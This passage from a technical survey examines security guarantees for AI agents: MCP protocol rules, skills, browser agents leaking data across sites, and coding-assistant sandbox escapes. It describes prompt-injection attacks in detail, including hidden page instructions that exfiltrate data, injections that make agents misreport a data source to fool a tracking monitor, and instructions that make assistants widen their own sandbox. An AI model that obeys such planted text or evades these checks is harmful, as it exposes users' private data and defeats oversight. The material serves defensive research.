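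Another new rule is weaker than its MUST suggests. If a client deals with several authorisation servers and an attacker runs one of them, the attacker may trick the client into handing over a code that an honest server issued. To prevent this, the client MUST check any issuer name in the response against the one it recorded earlier. However, the requirement for authorisation servers to include the name is only a SHOULD. If the name is missing and the server has not advertised that it sends one, the client proceeds without the check. A later revision is expected to make the name mandatory.

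A token covers a scope, such as `files:write`, which can include any number of actions, so even a correctly checked token doesn't establish consent to a particular email. When a server requires a further scope, the client requests it together with the earlier ones, so an agent can gradually accumulate permissions.

One rule does make user consent mandatory. It applies to proxy servers that use a single fixed identity with a third-party service on behalf of many clients. These proxies MUST get the user's consent for each newly registered client before forwarding that client to the service. But the user is agreeing to the connection, not to the messages that later pass through it.

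### Logging

Since July, a client that wants log messages has to ask for them in each request. Under the Model Context Protocol's logging rules, a server MUST NOT send them unasked and MAY send them when asked. A client can therefore turn the messages off, but it cannot make a server send them.

The revision also deprecates this logging feature. New servers should write to the standard error stream or use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting records from running software. *Deprecated features*, in Model Context Protocol's Python SDK documentation, confirms that the protocol itself has no replacement for the feature.

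This is only a small loss for anyone who needs an audit trail, because a server's author chooses what its log contains. The recommendation that clients log tool usage is more useful. The editor can record every call it dispatches, and the mail provider can record every message sent from the account. Comparing the two records would reveal mail that bypassed the editor, though only after it was sent.

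### AgentThread

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, automated much of this kind of reading. Their framework, AgentThread, published in June 2026, connects each clause to a formal model and, where possible, to a test of real software:

1. People collect a protocol's documentation, schemas and software. A program helps to extract the clauses and records the strength, the party bound and the source of each.
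2. The team turns these records into a model in TLA+, a language that describes a system as states and the steps between them. If a clause is ambiguous, the model includes every reading.
3. TLC, a program that searches such models, looks for a sequence of steps that violates a given security check.
4. An adapter replays the sequence on the real SDK. If there is nothing to run, because a mechanism does not exist, the team confirms its absence in the source code.

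A failed check counts as a breach of the protocol only if the check is based on a MUST. If it is based on a SHOULD, Zheng and colleagues call the failure a recommendation gap. The remaining failures are design gaps, where the team checked for a protection that the protocol neither requires nor recommends.

Researchers applied 11 checks to each of five agent protocols, including MCP and A2A, a protocol agents use to delegate work to each other. Of the 55 combinations, 35 produced a specification-level finding, 10 passed, and 10 did not apply or went unchecked. MCP passed none of the 10 checks that applied to it. The researchers supported the findings with 80 implementation tests.

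That result needs careful interpretation because several of MCP's failures are design gaps. TLC also searched only small models, limited to 12 operations, so a pass doesn't establish anything about larger systems. Any violation it finds is a definite sequence of steps that the team can inspect or replay.

#### The rule about sanitising outputs

The clearest breach of an MCP rule concerns the requirement that servers MUST sanitise tool outputs. In tests of three official reference servers, the server that fetches web pages let through all five of its injection patterns, and the servers for databases and code repositories let through all three of theirs. Five injection texts also passed through the MCP SDK unchanged, but this is weaker evidence because the SDK is a library and the rule binds servers.

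It is unclear whether anyone could comply with this rule. A program can remove dangerous characters from a database query, but no reliable procedure separates malicious instructions from ordinary text. A page-fetching server that deleted every instruction would also delete the steps in recipes and software manuals. Like "no harmful text", the rule gives a monitor no definite test to apply, so it provides no guarantee even when written as a MUST.

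#### Responsibility and the July revision

Zheng and colleagues also recorded who is responsible for each control and whether the software enforces it. They found 32 gaps across four of the protocols. In 18 of these, the specification assigned the responsibility but the SDK had no mechanism to carry it out. The identity check in a protocol called ANP was the only security control with both an owner and working enforcement.

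All of AgentThread's MCP findings predate the July revision. AgentThread used the November 2025 specification and version 1.26.0 of the SDK, and Yang and colleagues used an older specification. The July text keeps the rule about sanitising outputs, and consent and audit logs remain recommendations. One of AgentThread's sequences no longer applies as written, because it involved a credential that stayed valid after a session closed, and MCP no longer has sessions. However, short-lived tokens are still only a recommendation (SHOULD) for authorisation servers. New tests are needed to show whether newer SDKs enforce more than the old ones.

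### Two correct servers and a rule without an owner

Zheng and colleagues explain why checking each server is not enough, using an attack that the security company Snyk reported. An agent has two MCP servers. One fetches web pages, and the other converts local or remote files into Markdown. The user asks for a summary of a page that contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them by reading a private file with the second server and then sending its contents to the attacker with the first.

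Both servers work as intended, since the first is supposed to make web requests and the second to read files. The agent breaks the rule that text from the web must not cause it to read a local file and send the contents out. Each server handles only its own calls, so neither can recognise the violation. MCP does not make the host application responsible for enforcing the rule either.

The team modelled eight such combinations. Seven paired two different protocols or two groups of agents, and the eighth was a chain of MCP servers. Across the eight models, 30 of 43 security requirements failed in ways that appeared only in combination. No protocol assigned responsibility for behaviour that crosses from one protocol to another. Tests on software confirmed four findings for the chain of MCP servers. Most of the other combinations exist only as models, so those results show what the specifications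 permit, not how often deployed agents fail.

These failures are also hard to fix because no one is responsible for them. A researcher can report a bug in one server to its maintainer, but in the two-server attack, both maintainers could reply that their code works as intended.

The host application's vendor is best placed to take on the rule, because all calls to both servers pass through its product. The Model Context Protocol post on annotations likewise describes risk as a property of the whole session, since users combine tools from several servers. It suggests that a client could mark the session as tainted once a tool has read untrusted content, then require stricter approval. In the mail example, once the editor had fetched a page, it would require approval of the exact message for every send. The editor can enforce this for its own tool calls without trusting the servers' annotations,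 if it treats every result from outside as untrusted.

### Skills

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen products have adopted it, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The only required file, `SKILL.md`, has a header with a name and a description, followed by instructions in plain language.

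The agent reads the headers of all installed skills when it starts. If a skill's description seems relevant to the user's request, the agent reads the full instructions, which may include running a script. Normally only the script's output enters the prompt, so the model does not read the code it runs.

If the programmer installs a skill that turns summaries into newsletters, the skill's script could send mail directly, bypassing the editor's check on `send_mail` as any shell command could.

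#### What the specification fixes and what each product decides

Li and colleagues separate the properties that the specification fixes from those it leaves to the runtime, the product that loads and runs the skill.

| Property | Decided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the instructions | Specification | Plain language, which software cannot reliably compare with the description |
| Boundary between instructions and data | Specification | None |
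| Declaration of what the skill needs | Specification | Optional, and no runtime has to enforce it |
| Trust after installation | Specification | One approval covers later sessions and later versions |
| Where scripts run | Runtime | A vendor's sandbox or the user's machine |
| Isolation | Runtime | Anything from a sandbox to none |
| Access to files and the network | Runtime | Anything from a few resources to everything the user can reach |

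The same `SKILL.md` runs in a sandbox through the Claude API but with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Claude Code now has modes that isolate files and the network, but the user has to turn them on. Whether a skill is confined therefore depends on the product and its settings, so any claim about confinement has to name both.

A skill's author can use the optional `allowed-tools` field to list the tools the skill may use. Claude Code checks this field when it authorises tool use. Anthropic's Agent SDK doesn't read it, so a skill run through the SDK gets whatever tools the host application provides. Even where a runtime applies the list, if the list includes the shell, a script can do anything the shell can do.

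#### Why confinement is hard to judge

Li and colleagues write A for the set of all actions available to the agent and D for the actions that a skill declares. The specification does not require D to be complete, and it does not require the runtime to confine the skill to D. Every installed skill can therefore also use

A \ D,

which is everything the agent can do that the skill never declared.

A runtime can restrict a skill with a sandbox, but nobody can easily tell whether the restrictions suit that skill. If an operator blocks the network and a newsletter skill stops working, the skill may have needed the network to download a template or to upload the user's files. Allowing the connection makes the skill work again in both cases, so the operator still can't tell which it was. If the skill came with a complete and binding declaration of the access it needs, the operator could decide before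 installation whether that access was reasonable, and the runtime could refuse everything else.

ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 to 2024, had binding declarations. Each plugin listed its operations in a manifest, the model could call only those operations, and the code ran on the plugin provider's servers. But writing a manifest required programming skills, and a manifest could not express long procedures. Li and colleagues partly blame these limits for the low number of plugin developers and users. A binding declaration also would not prevent misuse of a declared permission. A newsletter skill allowed to send mail could still send the wrong mail, so the mail promise would need its own check.

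#### Approval that outlasts the content

When a user approves a skill, the approval applies to the skill's identity, not to a particular version of its files. The approval therefore still holds after someone changes the files, whether that person is the author or an attacker who has taken over the author's account. Li and colleagues describe a malicious campaign in July 2026 that collected SSH keys and cloud credentials from developers' machines and reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

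A host application could store a hash of the skill's whole folder and ask for approval again whenever a file changes. This would catch altered instructions and scripts, but not code that an unchanged script downloads when it runs. Blocking such downloads requires a network restriction outside the skill.

### Plugins inside the host application's process

Some host applications load plugins into their own process. These plugins have no protocol clauses to sort, because the plugin and the application share memory and can call each other's functions. The application's documentation may tell plugin authors to ask before sending anything, but that instruction binds only honest authors.

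A hostile plugin in the editor could call the function that contacts the mail server without going through the permission check. It could add its own message to the list of approved ones, or read the tokens that the editor holds for other servers. It could also replace the stored hashes that protect tool descriptions and skills. The attacks on OpenClaw by Niu and colleagues show that this is a practical problem, since malicious plugins always succeeded on the unhardened platforms.

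Every guarantee such an editor offers therefore depends on all its plugins, including future versions that install automatically, being free of malicious code and exploitable bugs. A vendor can remove this dependence only by moving the plugins out of the process that performs the check.

A separate process is not enough if it runs under the same user account. A plugin or a local MCP server could still change the editor's settings or read a credential file unless the operating system prevents it. The small sending program described earlier avoids this because it runs under its own account.

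## Keeping one site's data from another in browser agents

The browser's same-origin policy prevents one site's pages from reading another's. A browser agent can defeat the purpose of this policy without breaking it, because it reads pages, clicks, types and navigates in the user's own logged-in sessions, and so can carry data from one site to another. Suppose a user asks an agent to check a claim on a health insurer's site and then comment on a public bug report on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The user expects the comment to reveal nothing about the claim.

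### The same-origin policy

A page's origin consists of the scheme (such as HTTP or HTTPS), the host name and the port number in its address. Two pages have the same origin only if all three match. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a page served over HTTP from `www.example.com` on port 80. Another page in the same folder has the same origin, but the HTTPS version of the page has a different one, as does a copy at `example.com` or on port 8080.

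Most pages contain scripts, small programs that run in the browser. When a page loads, the browser labels its scripts and its data with the page's origin. If a script on page k tries to read data that belongs to page s, the browser allows it only if

o(k) = o(s),

where o(k) is the origin of page k.

A malicious page therefore cannot read the insurer's page, either in the next tab or embedded in an iframe, a frame that displays one page inside another. Sites can make exceptions for other sites they trust. Chromium is the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, and its *Web platform security guidelines* list the origin among the security boundaries that the team maintains. The check is exact and runs outside the scripts it restricts, so it can guarantee the separation as long as the browser has no exploitable bug.

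The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not the user. A user is allowed to copy a claim number from an insurer's page into a GitHub comment, because a user who does that presumably means to.

### How an agent carries data across

An agent copies and pastes for the user. When it reads the insurance claim, the text enters its interaction history, which the framework includes in later prompts. The agent then opens the bug report on GitHub, where an attacker has posted a comment with instructions to include the claim details in the reply. The agent types them into the comment box and submits. The browser doesn't block this because no script on GitHub's page has tried to read the insurer's page.

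Developers often build agents to carry data between sites. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, describes a commercial agent that drops a page's content when it switches tabs. With every action, the model writes itself a short plain-text note, so it can, for example, record an order number in one tab and enter it in another. The note doesn't record which site the information came from.

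Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browser agents in January and February 2026 for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026). Four read iframes from other origins: ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox read no iframes, though Edge's agent freely read other tabs. The researchers demonstrated a full data theft on Atlas. Their page embedded a page from another origin and told the agent to put a summary of everything into a form, which then submitted itself. The other three agents that read iframes met the conditions for the same attack, but the researchers did not demonstrate a working injection on them.

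The attack also needs a sensitive site that allows other sites to embed it, which many sites forbid. But it can also run in the other direction, with a malicious advertisement in an iframe stealing data from the page around it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in browsers like these, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. The policy therefore no longer guarantees that one site's data is kept from another, and only makes theft less likely.

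### SOPBench

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues published SOPBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents leak data in this way. It has ten kinds of source page that hold private data, such as banking, email and insurance pages, and five kinds of sink page where a leak would do harm: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Nearly all of the 50 combinations are tested on synthetic pages. In each run with an attacker, the user gives the agent an ordinary task on the source page and then another on the sink page, where the attacker has planted an instruction. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker asked for.

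The team tested five agentic browsers with six models in total. The three open-source browsers had 100 runs per combination. Comet and Atlas had only three runs per combination, because a person had to operate them.

The rates varied widely with the sink page. The open-source browser BrowserOS, running GPT-5.4, leaked data to Reddit in 3–42% of runs, depending on the source. After another model refined the injections against BrowserOS, the range rose to 31–73%. With Google Forms as the sink, handwritten injections succeeded every time for nine of the ten kinds of source, perhaps because a form is a natural place to enter personal details. Across all combinations, Atlas leaked data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 92 of 150. Newer models resist injection better, so current rates may be lower.

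Leaks also happened without an attacker, but only in one set-up. The team embedded the source page in an iframe on the sink page and had the user ask BrowserOS to write a summary of the whole page in a text box. Private data reached the sink page in every run with all three models. This result follows almost directly from the user's request for everything on the page, so it is weak evidence of how often such accidents happen. The team saw no leaks when the agent visited the two pages one after the other and neither contained an injection.

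### SOPGuard and the problem of paraphrase

In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommended extending the same-origin policy to agents. Wang and colleagues did this for BrowserOS with a system called SOPGuard, which works in four steps:

1. **Labels.** When a tool reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with the page's origin.
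2. **Propagation.** After each response, SOPGuard asks the model which new pieces of data the response contains and which stored items it used to produce them. Each new piece receives all the origins of those items.
3. **Check.** Before a tool writes text into a page, SOPGuard finds the text's labels and compares them with the page's origin.
4. **Confirmation.** If any label differs, SOPGuard holds the write and shows the user both origins, with buttons to approve or deny.

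An approved transfer then resembles copying the data by hand, which the same-origin policy has always allowed. On SOPBench, SOPGuard reduced violations to zero with and without an attacker. The agent completed about as many tasks as it did without SOPGuard and took 2.07% to 5.79% longer.

Paraphrased data is hard to detect. Suppose the claim concerns an insulin pump, and the agent writes on GitHub that the user has trouble getting diabetes equipment covered. The two texts may share no phrase, in which case a search for copied text would find nothing. SOPGuard depends on the model to report where the sentence came from.

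Models identify the origins of data well when nobody interferes. The team compared the origins each model reported with those human annotators assigned, scoring each answer by the number of origins in both sets divided by the number in either. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 averaged at least 0.955 with data from two to ten origins.

But an attacker who can hijack the model can also try to corrupt its answer. The team wrote injections that told the agent to leak the data and name the sink page as its only source. Handwritten injections barely raised the violation rate, and automatically refined ones raised it slightly after many more attempts. SOPGuard therefore reduces leaks substantially but cannot guarantee that none occur. Its zero violation rate on SOPBench is also little evidence that it prevents paraphrased leaks, because the benchmark counts only exact copies as violations.

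Instead of this hyperproperty, a monitor can enforce a stricter rule that does not depend on trusting the model. The monitor labels everything the agent writes with every origin the agent has read so far. This catches every paraphrase, but once the agent has visited the insurer's site, the monitor must interrupt the user for approval of every GitHub comment. Wang and colleagues rejected the rule for this reason, and Vardanyan warns that people who receive too many requests approve them without reading.

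The check also has to cover every way an agent can send data. Wang and colleagues describe it for tools that write text into pages, but an agent can also leak a claim number by opening a URL that contains it.

Detecting hostile pages beforehand is not a good substitute. None of the five detectors the team tested had both few misses and few false alarms. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of the contaminated pages but flagged between 6% and 44% of clean ones, depending on the site. A detector also can't help when the agent leaks data by accident.

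### Rules on requests

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks the requests that the browser sends to websites because of the semantic gap. A click at certain coordinates might open an email or delete it, depending on the page, so a rule about clicks means little. Rules about the agent's navigation tool are also easy to bypass. When the team blocked direct navigation to one site, the agent reached it by clicking a search engine result, but the browser still had to send a request to the site.

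Requests have a more stable meaning, but someone has to define it. In CELLMATE, a site's developers publish an "agent sitemap" that lists the security-relevant requests and names the action each one performs. For Amazon, a particular request to the checkout address is labeled `PlaceOrder`. Policies allow an action, deny it, or allow it under a condition, such as a total of at most $50. Two orders of $49 would each satisfy that condition, so CELLMATE can also limit the number of orders.

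Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available policies, but no web content. It selects the sites and the smallest set of policies that the task needs, and the user confirms them. The permissions stay fixed until the user changes them. The models tested chose the right policies in over 94% of tasks for each type of site. Some of the remaining errors gave the agent too much access, and a user who confirms without reading will not catch them.

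To test enforcement, the team replaced the agent with scripts that carried out 12 attacks on GitLab, a site similar to GitHub. CELLMATE blocked all 12, including attempts to delete a project and add an attacker's access key. The sample is small, but it is good evidence about the enforcement code because the scripts acted as a fully hijacked agent and did not depend on fooling a model. CELLMATE made a series of page visits take 7.25% longer with 100 sitemap entries and 15% longer with 300.

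CELLMATE can guarantee that the agent sends no request outside the confirmed policy, if the sitemap is correct and the interception is complete. If the user asks only for a GitHub comment, the agent cannot open the insurer's site. But if the task includes both sites, CELLMATE lets the agent read the claim and post a comment without checking whether the comment contains the claim. Meng and colleagues explicitly leave data tracking out of scope. CELLMATE also doesn't check messages over WebSockets, the lasting connections that many sites use for live updates.

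### Chrome's origin sets and critic

Google combines fixed checks with models. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), a December post by a member of Chrome's security team, describes two sets of origins for each task. The agent may only read from "read-only" origins, but it may also click and type on "read-writable" ones. If an iframe's origin is in neither set, Chrome does not send its content to the model.

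A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the main model proposes and vetoes those that do not serve the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a page cannot reach it directly. A hijacked main model would still propose those actions, so a page may still influence the critic indirectly.

| Protection | Fixed code | Model |
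|---|---|---|
| Origin sets | Keeps the agent to the listed origins | Judges whether a new origin is relevant to the task |
| Critic | Stops an action after a veto | Decides whether to veto |
| Addresses written by the model | Allows only known, public addresses | None |
| Sensitive sites, such as banks | Asks the user before opening a site on a list | None |
| Purchases, payments and messages | Some of the checks | Other checks, which help to recognise that an action needs confirmation |
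| Injection detection | Blocks actions after a detection | Decides whether a page contains an attack |

The restriction on addresses closes the route that a complete SOPGuard would also have to check. The origin sets can guarantee that a hijacked agent does not click or type on an unlisted site, but not that the list is right, because a model helps choose it. If the agent may read the insurer's site and write to GitHub, the sets allow the leak, and only the critic or a confirmation might stop it. Parker gives no success rates for attacks on any of these layers, although Google offers up to $20,000 for demonstrated breaches.

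#### What has shipped

Parker wrote that Chrome's first version tracked only the read-writable set. That version therefore did not yet include the design's rule for hiding unrelated iframes from the model. Google launched the agent, called auto browse, on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). In tests by Roesner and Kohlbrenner around that date, Chrome with Gemini read iframes from other origins, which fits Parker's account.

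By August, the critic was part of auto browse. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) also reports that auto browse stops for approval before steps such as payments and mass emails, and that Chrome's history marks pages the agent opened in the background. But it says only that Google is "extending" site isolation to limit agents to relevant origins, and it does not mention the read-only set. Anyone planning to rely on that set should first test whether the agent can read an unrelated iframe.

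A browser could contain a check on navigation to new origins without enforcing it, so source code alone would not show whether the check is enforced. In code from Chromium (2025), the check runs only if a feature setting is on and nobody disabled the agent's safety checks when starting the browser. Another Chromium setting makes the browser request a verdict from a server but only log it.

### SPIDES and the case against origins

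In *SPIDES* (October 2026), Zverev, Kim and colleagues argue that an origin is the wrong unit for protecting a user's data, because some transfers between sites are useful and some within a site are harmful. They tested both cases on simulated websites.

In the useful case, the user asks the agent to compare a discount on a deals site with the usual price on a shopping search engine, so the agent has to carry the product's name from one site to the other. SOPGuard prompted for approval in all 25 runs, but SPIDES did not in 21 of them. In the harmful case, a private message on a social network contains an instruction to copy the user's recovery email address into the user's public profile. Because both pages have the same origin, SOPGuard never prompted for approval and the address became public in all 25 runs, whereas SPIDES prevented every disclosure.

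#### Labels and masking

SPIDES labels individual parts of a page. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and those operators add two labels to their pages' HTML. One records whether the operator vouches for the content, and the other lists the origins that may read it. GitHub could mark comments as untrusted, and the insurer could make a claim readable only by the user and the insurer. SPIDES treats everything on unlisted sites as untrusted and public.

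Before the model reads a page, SPIDES replaces untrusted or private parts with placeholders such as `[var_2]`. The model can pass a placeholder to a second, isolated model that has no tools, and gets another placeholder back. The first model can also ask to see the content, but the content's "untrusted" or "private" label then applies to that model's whole context for the rest of the task. For example, after the model opens one untrusted comment, SPIDES treats everything the model does as influenced by that comment.

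This also deals with paraphrase, because whatever the model writes receives the combined label of everything it has seen, and rewording cannot remove that label. Wang and colleagues rejected this strict rule, but the placeholders keep most private text out of the context, which reduces unnecessary approval requests.

#### When the agent may act

SPIDES applies two conditions. P_T holds if neither the agent's context nor the content of the action includes anything untrusted. P_F holds if the destination may read everything involved:

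o ∈ R_arg ∩ R_ctx,

where o is the destination's origin, R_arg is the set of permitted readers for the placeholders in the action, and R_ctx is the set for everything the model has seen.

Clicking, navigating or submitting on a trusted site might use the user's account, so these actions require P_T. Typing without submitting, and any of these actions on an untrusted site, can only send data, so they require either P_T or P_F. If an action fails its test, SPIDES asks the user. It always blocks tools that run code in the page, because it cannot determine their effects in advance.

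In the social network example, the private message has made the context untrusted, so P_T fails. P_F lets the agent type the address into the profile, because the site is already allowed to read it. To publish the address, the agent must click "Save changes", which requires P_T, so SPIDES blocks the click.

#### Results on MicroNet

The team built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. For most attacks, they simulated the worst case by replacing the main model's next actions with the attacker's once the attacker's instruction reached it. The results therefore depend much less on how well a particular model resists injection.

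Across five models, no attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard. UCM, which also hides untrusted content but does not track private data, let through 4.6% to 6.8%. SOPGuard's high figure reflects its narrow scope more than how well it does its job. It is meant only to stop private data from leaking to another origin, and only 17 of the 56 attacks attempted that. The others stayed within one site or tried to make the agent do something harmful, such as placing an order.

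Across five models, SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. It did best with GPT-5.6 Sol, though an undefended agent using that model completed about 91%. With Claude Opus 5.5, SPIDES completed more tasks than the undefended agent, partly because hiding passwords from the model avoided some refusals. SPIDES asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, and roughly doubled the estimated cost of a task. The tests assumed a user who recognises every unsafe request, so careless approval would raise the attack rate above zero.

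#### What SPIDES leaves open

If P_T holds, SPIDES lets private data go anywhere, because no attacker influenced the decision. The agent can therefore still leak data by mistake. For example, if the agent has seen nothing untrusted and accidentally puts the claim into a GitHub comment, SPIDES allows it without asking the user. SOPGuard would probably ask, because its check does not depend on who caused the transfer.

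SPIDES also cannot distinguish between recipients on one site. If a webmail provider may read a private message, P_F does not distinguish between typing it into an email to a colleague and one to a stranger. The largest practical drawback of SPIDES is that every trusted site has to add labels and keep them correct. If an operator forgets to label private data, SPIDES treats it as public.

### Four different guarantees

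| System | What it can guarantee | What the guarantee depends on | Could the claim still reach GitHub? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPGuard | A write that carries another origin's label waits for the user | A model's tracing of derived text | Yes, if the model reports the wrong source |
| CELLMATE | No request outside the confirmed policy | Correct sitemaps and complete interception | Yes, inside a permitted comment |
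| Chrome's origin sets | No clicking or typing on unlisted origins | A model's choice of origins | Yes, if both sites are on the list |
| SPIDES | No disclosure or account action under an attacker's influence without approval | Operators' labels and the user's list of trusted sites | Yes, by the agent's own mistake |

All four also require the user or a model to make some decisions correctly. The most reliable way to enforce "nothing from the insurer ever reaches GitHub" is to use a separate agent session for each site, with no shared notes or tabs. Each session must start with an empty history, because Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas could use its chat history to bring in content from other tabs. Each session must also be blocked from opening the other's site, which CELLMATE's rules or a simple list of allowed domains can enforce. The agent then cannot do tasks that need both sites.

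### Agents in browser extensions

Some agents are built into the browser, and others are extensions. Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution users about Claude for Chrome, an extension, because it can inject JavaScript into web pages. A check on the agent's typing and clicking tools does not cover a script that reads or changes the page directly. To guarantee that one site's data is kept from another, an extension therefore has to disable script injection or put it behind the same check.

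An extension can still enforce useful rules. CELLMATE, for example, blocks requests without changing the browser or the agent. But its guarantee depends on no other extension or privileged part of the browser interfering with those requests. An extension's background code also cannot read pages, so CELLMATE injects scripts that watch values such as the order total and save them before the page disappears. If the agent acts faster than the page updates, the saved total may be wrong, so CELLMATE uses a proxy to slow the agent down.

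Code inside the browser can withhold an iframe before any text reaches the model and stop a navigation before it begins, and it does not depend on other extensions behaving well. Meng and colleagues say that this placement gives the strongest enforcement, but it requires the browser's vendor to build the check or somebody to maintain a modified browser. A firewall or proxy outside the browser can also block a site reliably, though it may block the user's own visits too.

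A company that relies on an extension can use Chrome's enterprise policies to control which other extensions its employees install. On a private computer, the user has to keep out extensions that could interfere, including any that turn malicious after an update.

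## Protecting the files that coding assistants write and other programs trust

Coding assistants edit files and run commands on the programmer's machine. Vendors commonly let the assistant work freely inside the project folder and require approval for anything outside it. An operating system can enforce "no writes outside the project folder" exactly. But users tend to rely on a broader promise, that nothing the assistant does will affect the rest of the machine without their approval. That promise can fail even if the assistant never writes outside the folder, because editors, version control and build tools read the files in the folder and act on them.

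### Codex's permission stack

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven agent products, nearly all of them coding assistants, and found the most extensive safety controls in Codex, OpenAI's open-source assistant. Suppose Codex is about to run `git push`, which uploads the project's code to a server.

Codex adds to its prompt the `AGENTS.md` files from the project's top folder down to the current one. One of these files may tell the model never to push, but the model can ignore that instruction, and anyone who contributes to the project can rewrite it or add a malicious one. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41% to 84% of attacks succeeded when instructions were planted in similar rule files for Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Those tests used 2025 models, and newer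 ones resist such attacks better.

Permission rules are the first layer of ordinary code. Each rule matches the beginning of a command and returns "allow", "prompt" or "forbidden". A rule can include examples of commands that it should and should not match, and Codex checks the rule against these examples when it loads the file. If the rule that allows `git status` lists `git push` as a command it must not match, an editing mistake that made the rule match `git push` would cause an error when the file loads.

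Hooks can block a tool call. Codex copied the names of the events that trigger hooks almost word for word from Claude Code.

If the command would normally need the user's approval, a classifier called Guardian reviews it in a separate model session. Guardian receives the exact planned action, a shortened transcript and a written policy. If it times out or returns a malformed answer, Codex treats that as a refusal. Guardian is still a language model, so its verdicts reduce risk but don't guarantee safety. User approval remains available as a fallback, but it has the same weaknesses as framework approval gates.

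The operating-system sandbox applies when the command runs. On Linux, Codex gives the command a read-only view of the file system, except for listed folders, and can block its network access. Codex uses the built-in sandbox on macOS and the permissions of restricted accounts on Windows. The sandbox enforces its limits without interpreting the command, so a misleading command name cannot bypass them.

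#### Differences between products

A sandbox takes thousands of lines of code, and some vendors choose not to build one. The makers of Pi, a deliberately minimal assistant, argue that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Hermes, one of the largest products in the study, also has no sandbox of its own and relies on containers or other environments that the user chooses. It blocks twelve patterns of destructive command even when the user has turned approvals off.

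Defaults also differ. *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026) reviewed three assistants in May. Claude Code's sandbox was optional and covered only shell commands and the programs they start. Cursor's desktop editor for macOS had its sandbox on by default and let the assistant write and run programs inside the project without asking.

#### Who can change each control

| Control | Who normally sets it | Can the project's own files change it? |
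|---|---|---|
| Instructions | User and project contributors | Yes |
| Permission rules | User or company administrator | In some products; Cursor's command-line version reads a permissions file in the project |
| Hooks | User and project contributors | In some products, once the user trusts the folder |
| Classifier | Vendor, through the policy and the model | Not directly, but text from the project may influence the verdict |
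| User approval | User, through the settings | Not by design, but it has happened |
| Sandbox | User or administrator | Not by design, but the assistant itself has been able to widen it |

The last two rows come from flaws that vendors have since fixed. Liu and colleagues describe one in GitHub Copilot, where instructions hidden in a source file could make the assistant change the editor's settings so that terminal commands no longer needed approval. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) describes a flaw in Codex, where a folder name that the model generated could become the sandbox's writable area. OpenAI changed the boundary to depend on where the user started the session. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026) describes a similar flaw in Cursor, which was fixed in version 3.0. In both Codex and Cursor, the sandbox enforced its boundary correctly, but the agent had chosen the boundary, so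 the control failed Anderson's requirement that a mechanism be tamper-proof.

Administrators can avoid some of these problems by keeping rules outside the project. Plaskett notes that a "deny" rule in Claude Code's centrally managed settings takes effect before the classifier runs, and that nothing can override it. Hermes checks only at startup whether approvals are turned off, so that a malicious skill cannot change the setting during a session.

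### How another program undoes the sandbox

The clearest example of the problem is Git, the program that records changes to a project's code. Git keeps settings in the project folder, and these can name programs for it to start. If a hidden instruction makes the assistant change those settings, the sandbox allows the write because the file is inside the project. When the programmer later saves work with Git, it runs outside the sandbox and starts the attacker's chosen program with the programmer's full permissions.

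Git acted as a confused deputy, but neither it nor the sandbox reports an error, because the sandbox enforced its rule and Git followed its settings. Cursor had this flaw until version 2.5. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) records that the attack required no action by the user, since Git runs such programs automatically.

Let W be the set of files that the assistant can write, and R the set of files from which programs outside the sandbox take commands or settings. The sandbox isolates the assistant only if

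W ∩ R = ∅,

or if every program that reads a file in both sets checks it first. The vendor controls W. But R depends on which editor extensions, build tools and background services the programmer has installed, and the vendor cannot know all of them.

A program started this way can also read any mail credential stored under the programmer's account. That breaks the mail promise unless only the separate sending program has the credential.

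### IDEsaster

In December 2025, The Hacker News reported that the security researcher Ari Marzouk had found over 30 flaws in code editors with AI assistants. Marzouk named them IDEsaster, after "IDE", the usual abbreviation for such an editor. Twenty-four of the flaws received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. Marzouk's attack methods worked on every AI editor tested.

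The attacks combine an injected instruction, a tool call that the product approves automatically, and an ordinary feature of the editor. In one group, the editor would run a program named in its settings. In another, the editor would contact a web address named in a project file and reveal private data in the request. Both features predate assistants in editors, so their designers could assume that a person had written the settings. The assistants' designers assumed that writing a file inside the project was harmless, so their products approved it without asking.

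Vendors fixed many of these products separately. For Claude Code, Anthropic responded to two of the groups with a security warning, which leaves the decision to the user. Marzouk attributes the pattern to vendors leaving the underlying editor out of their threat model because its features had been there for years.

The same report describes a related flaw in Codex. Files in a project could list commands for starting MCP servers, and Codex ran them at startup without asking the user. Codex treated the project's settings as if the user had written them, so the commands could run without any error by the model.

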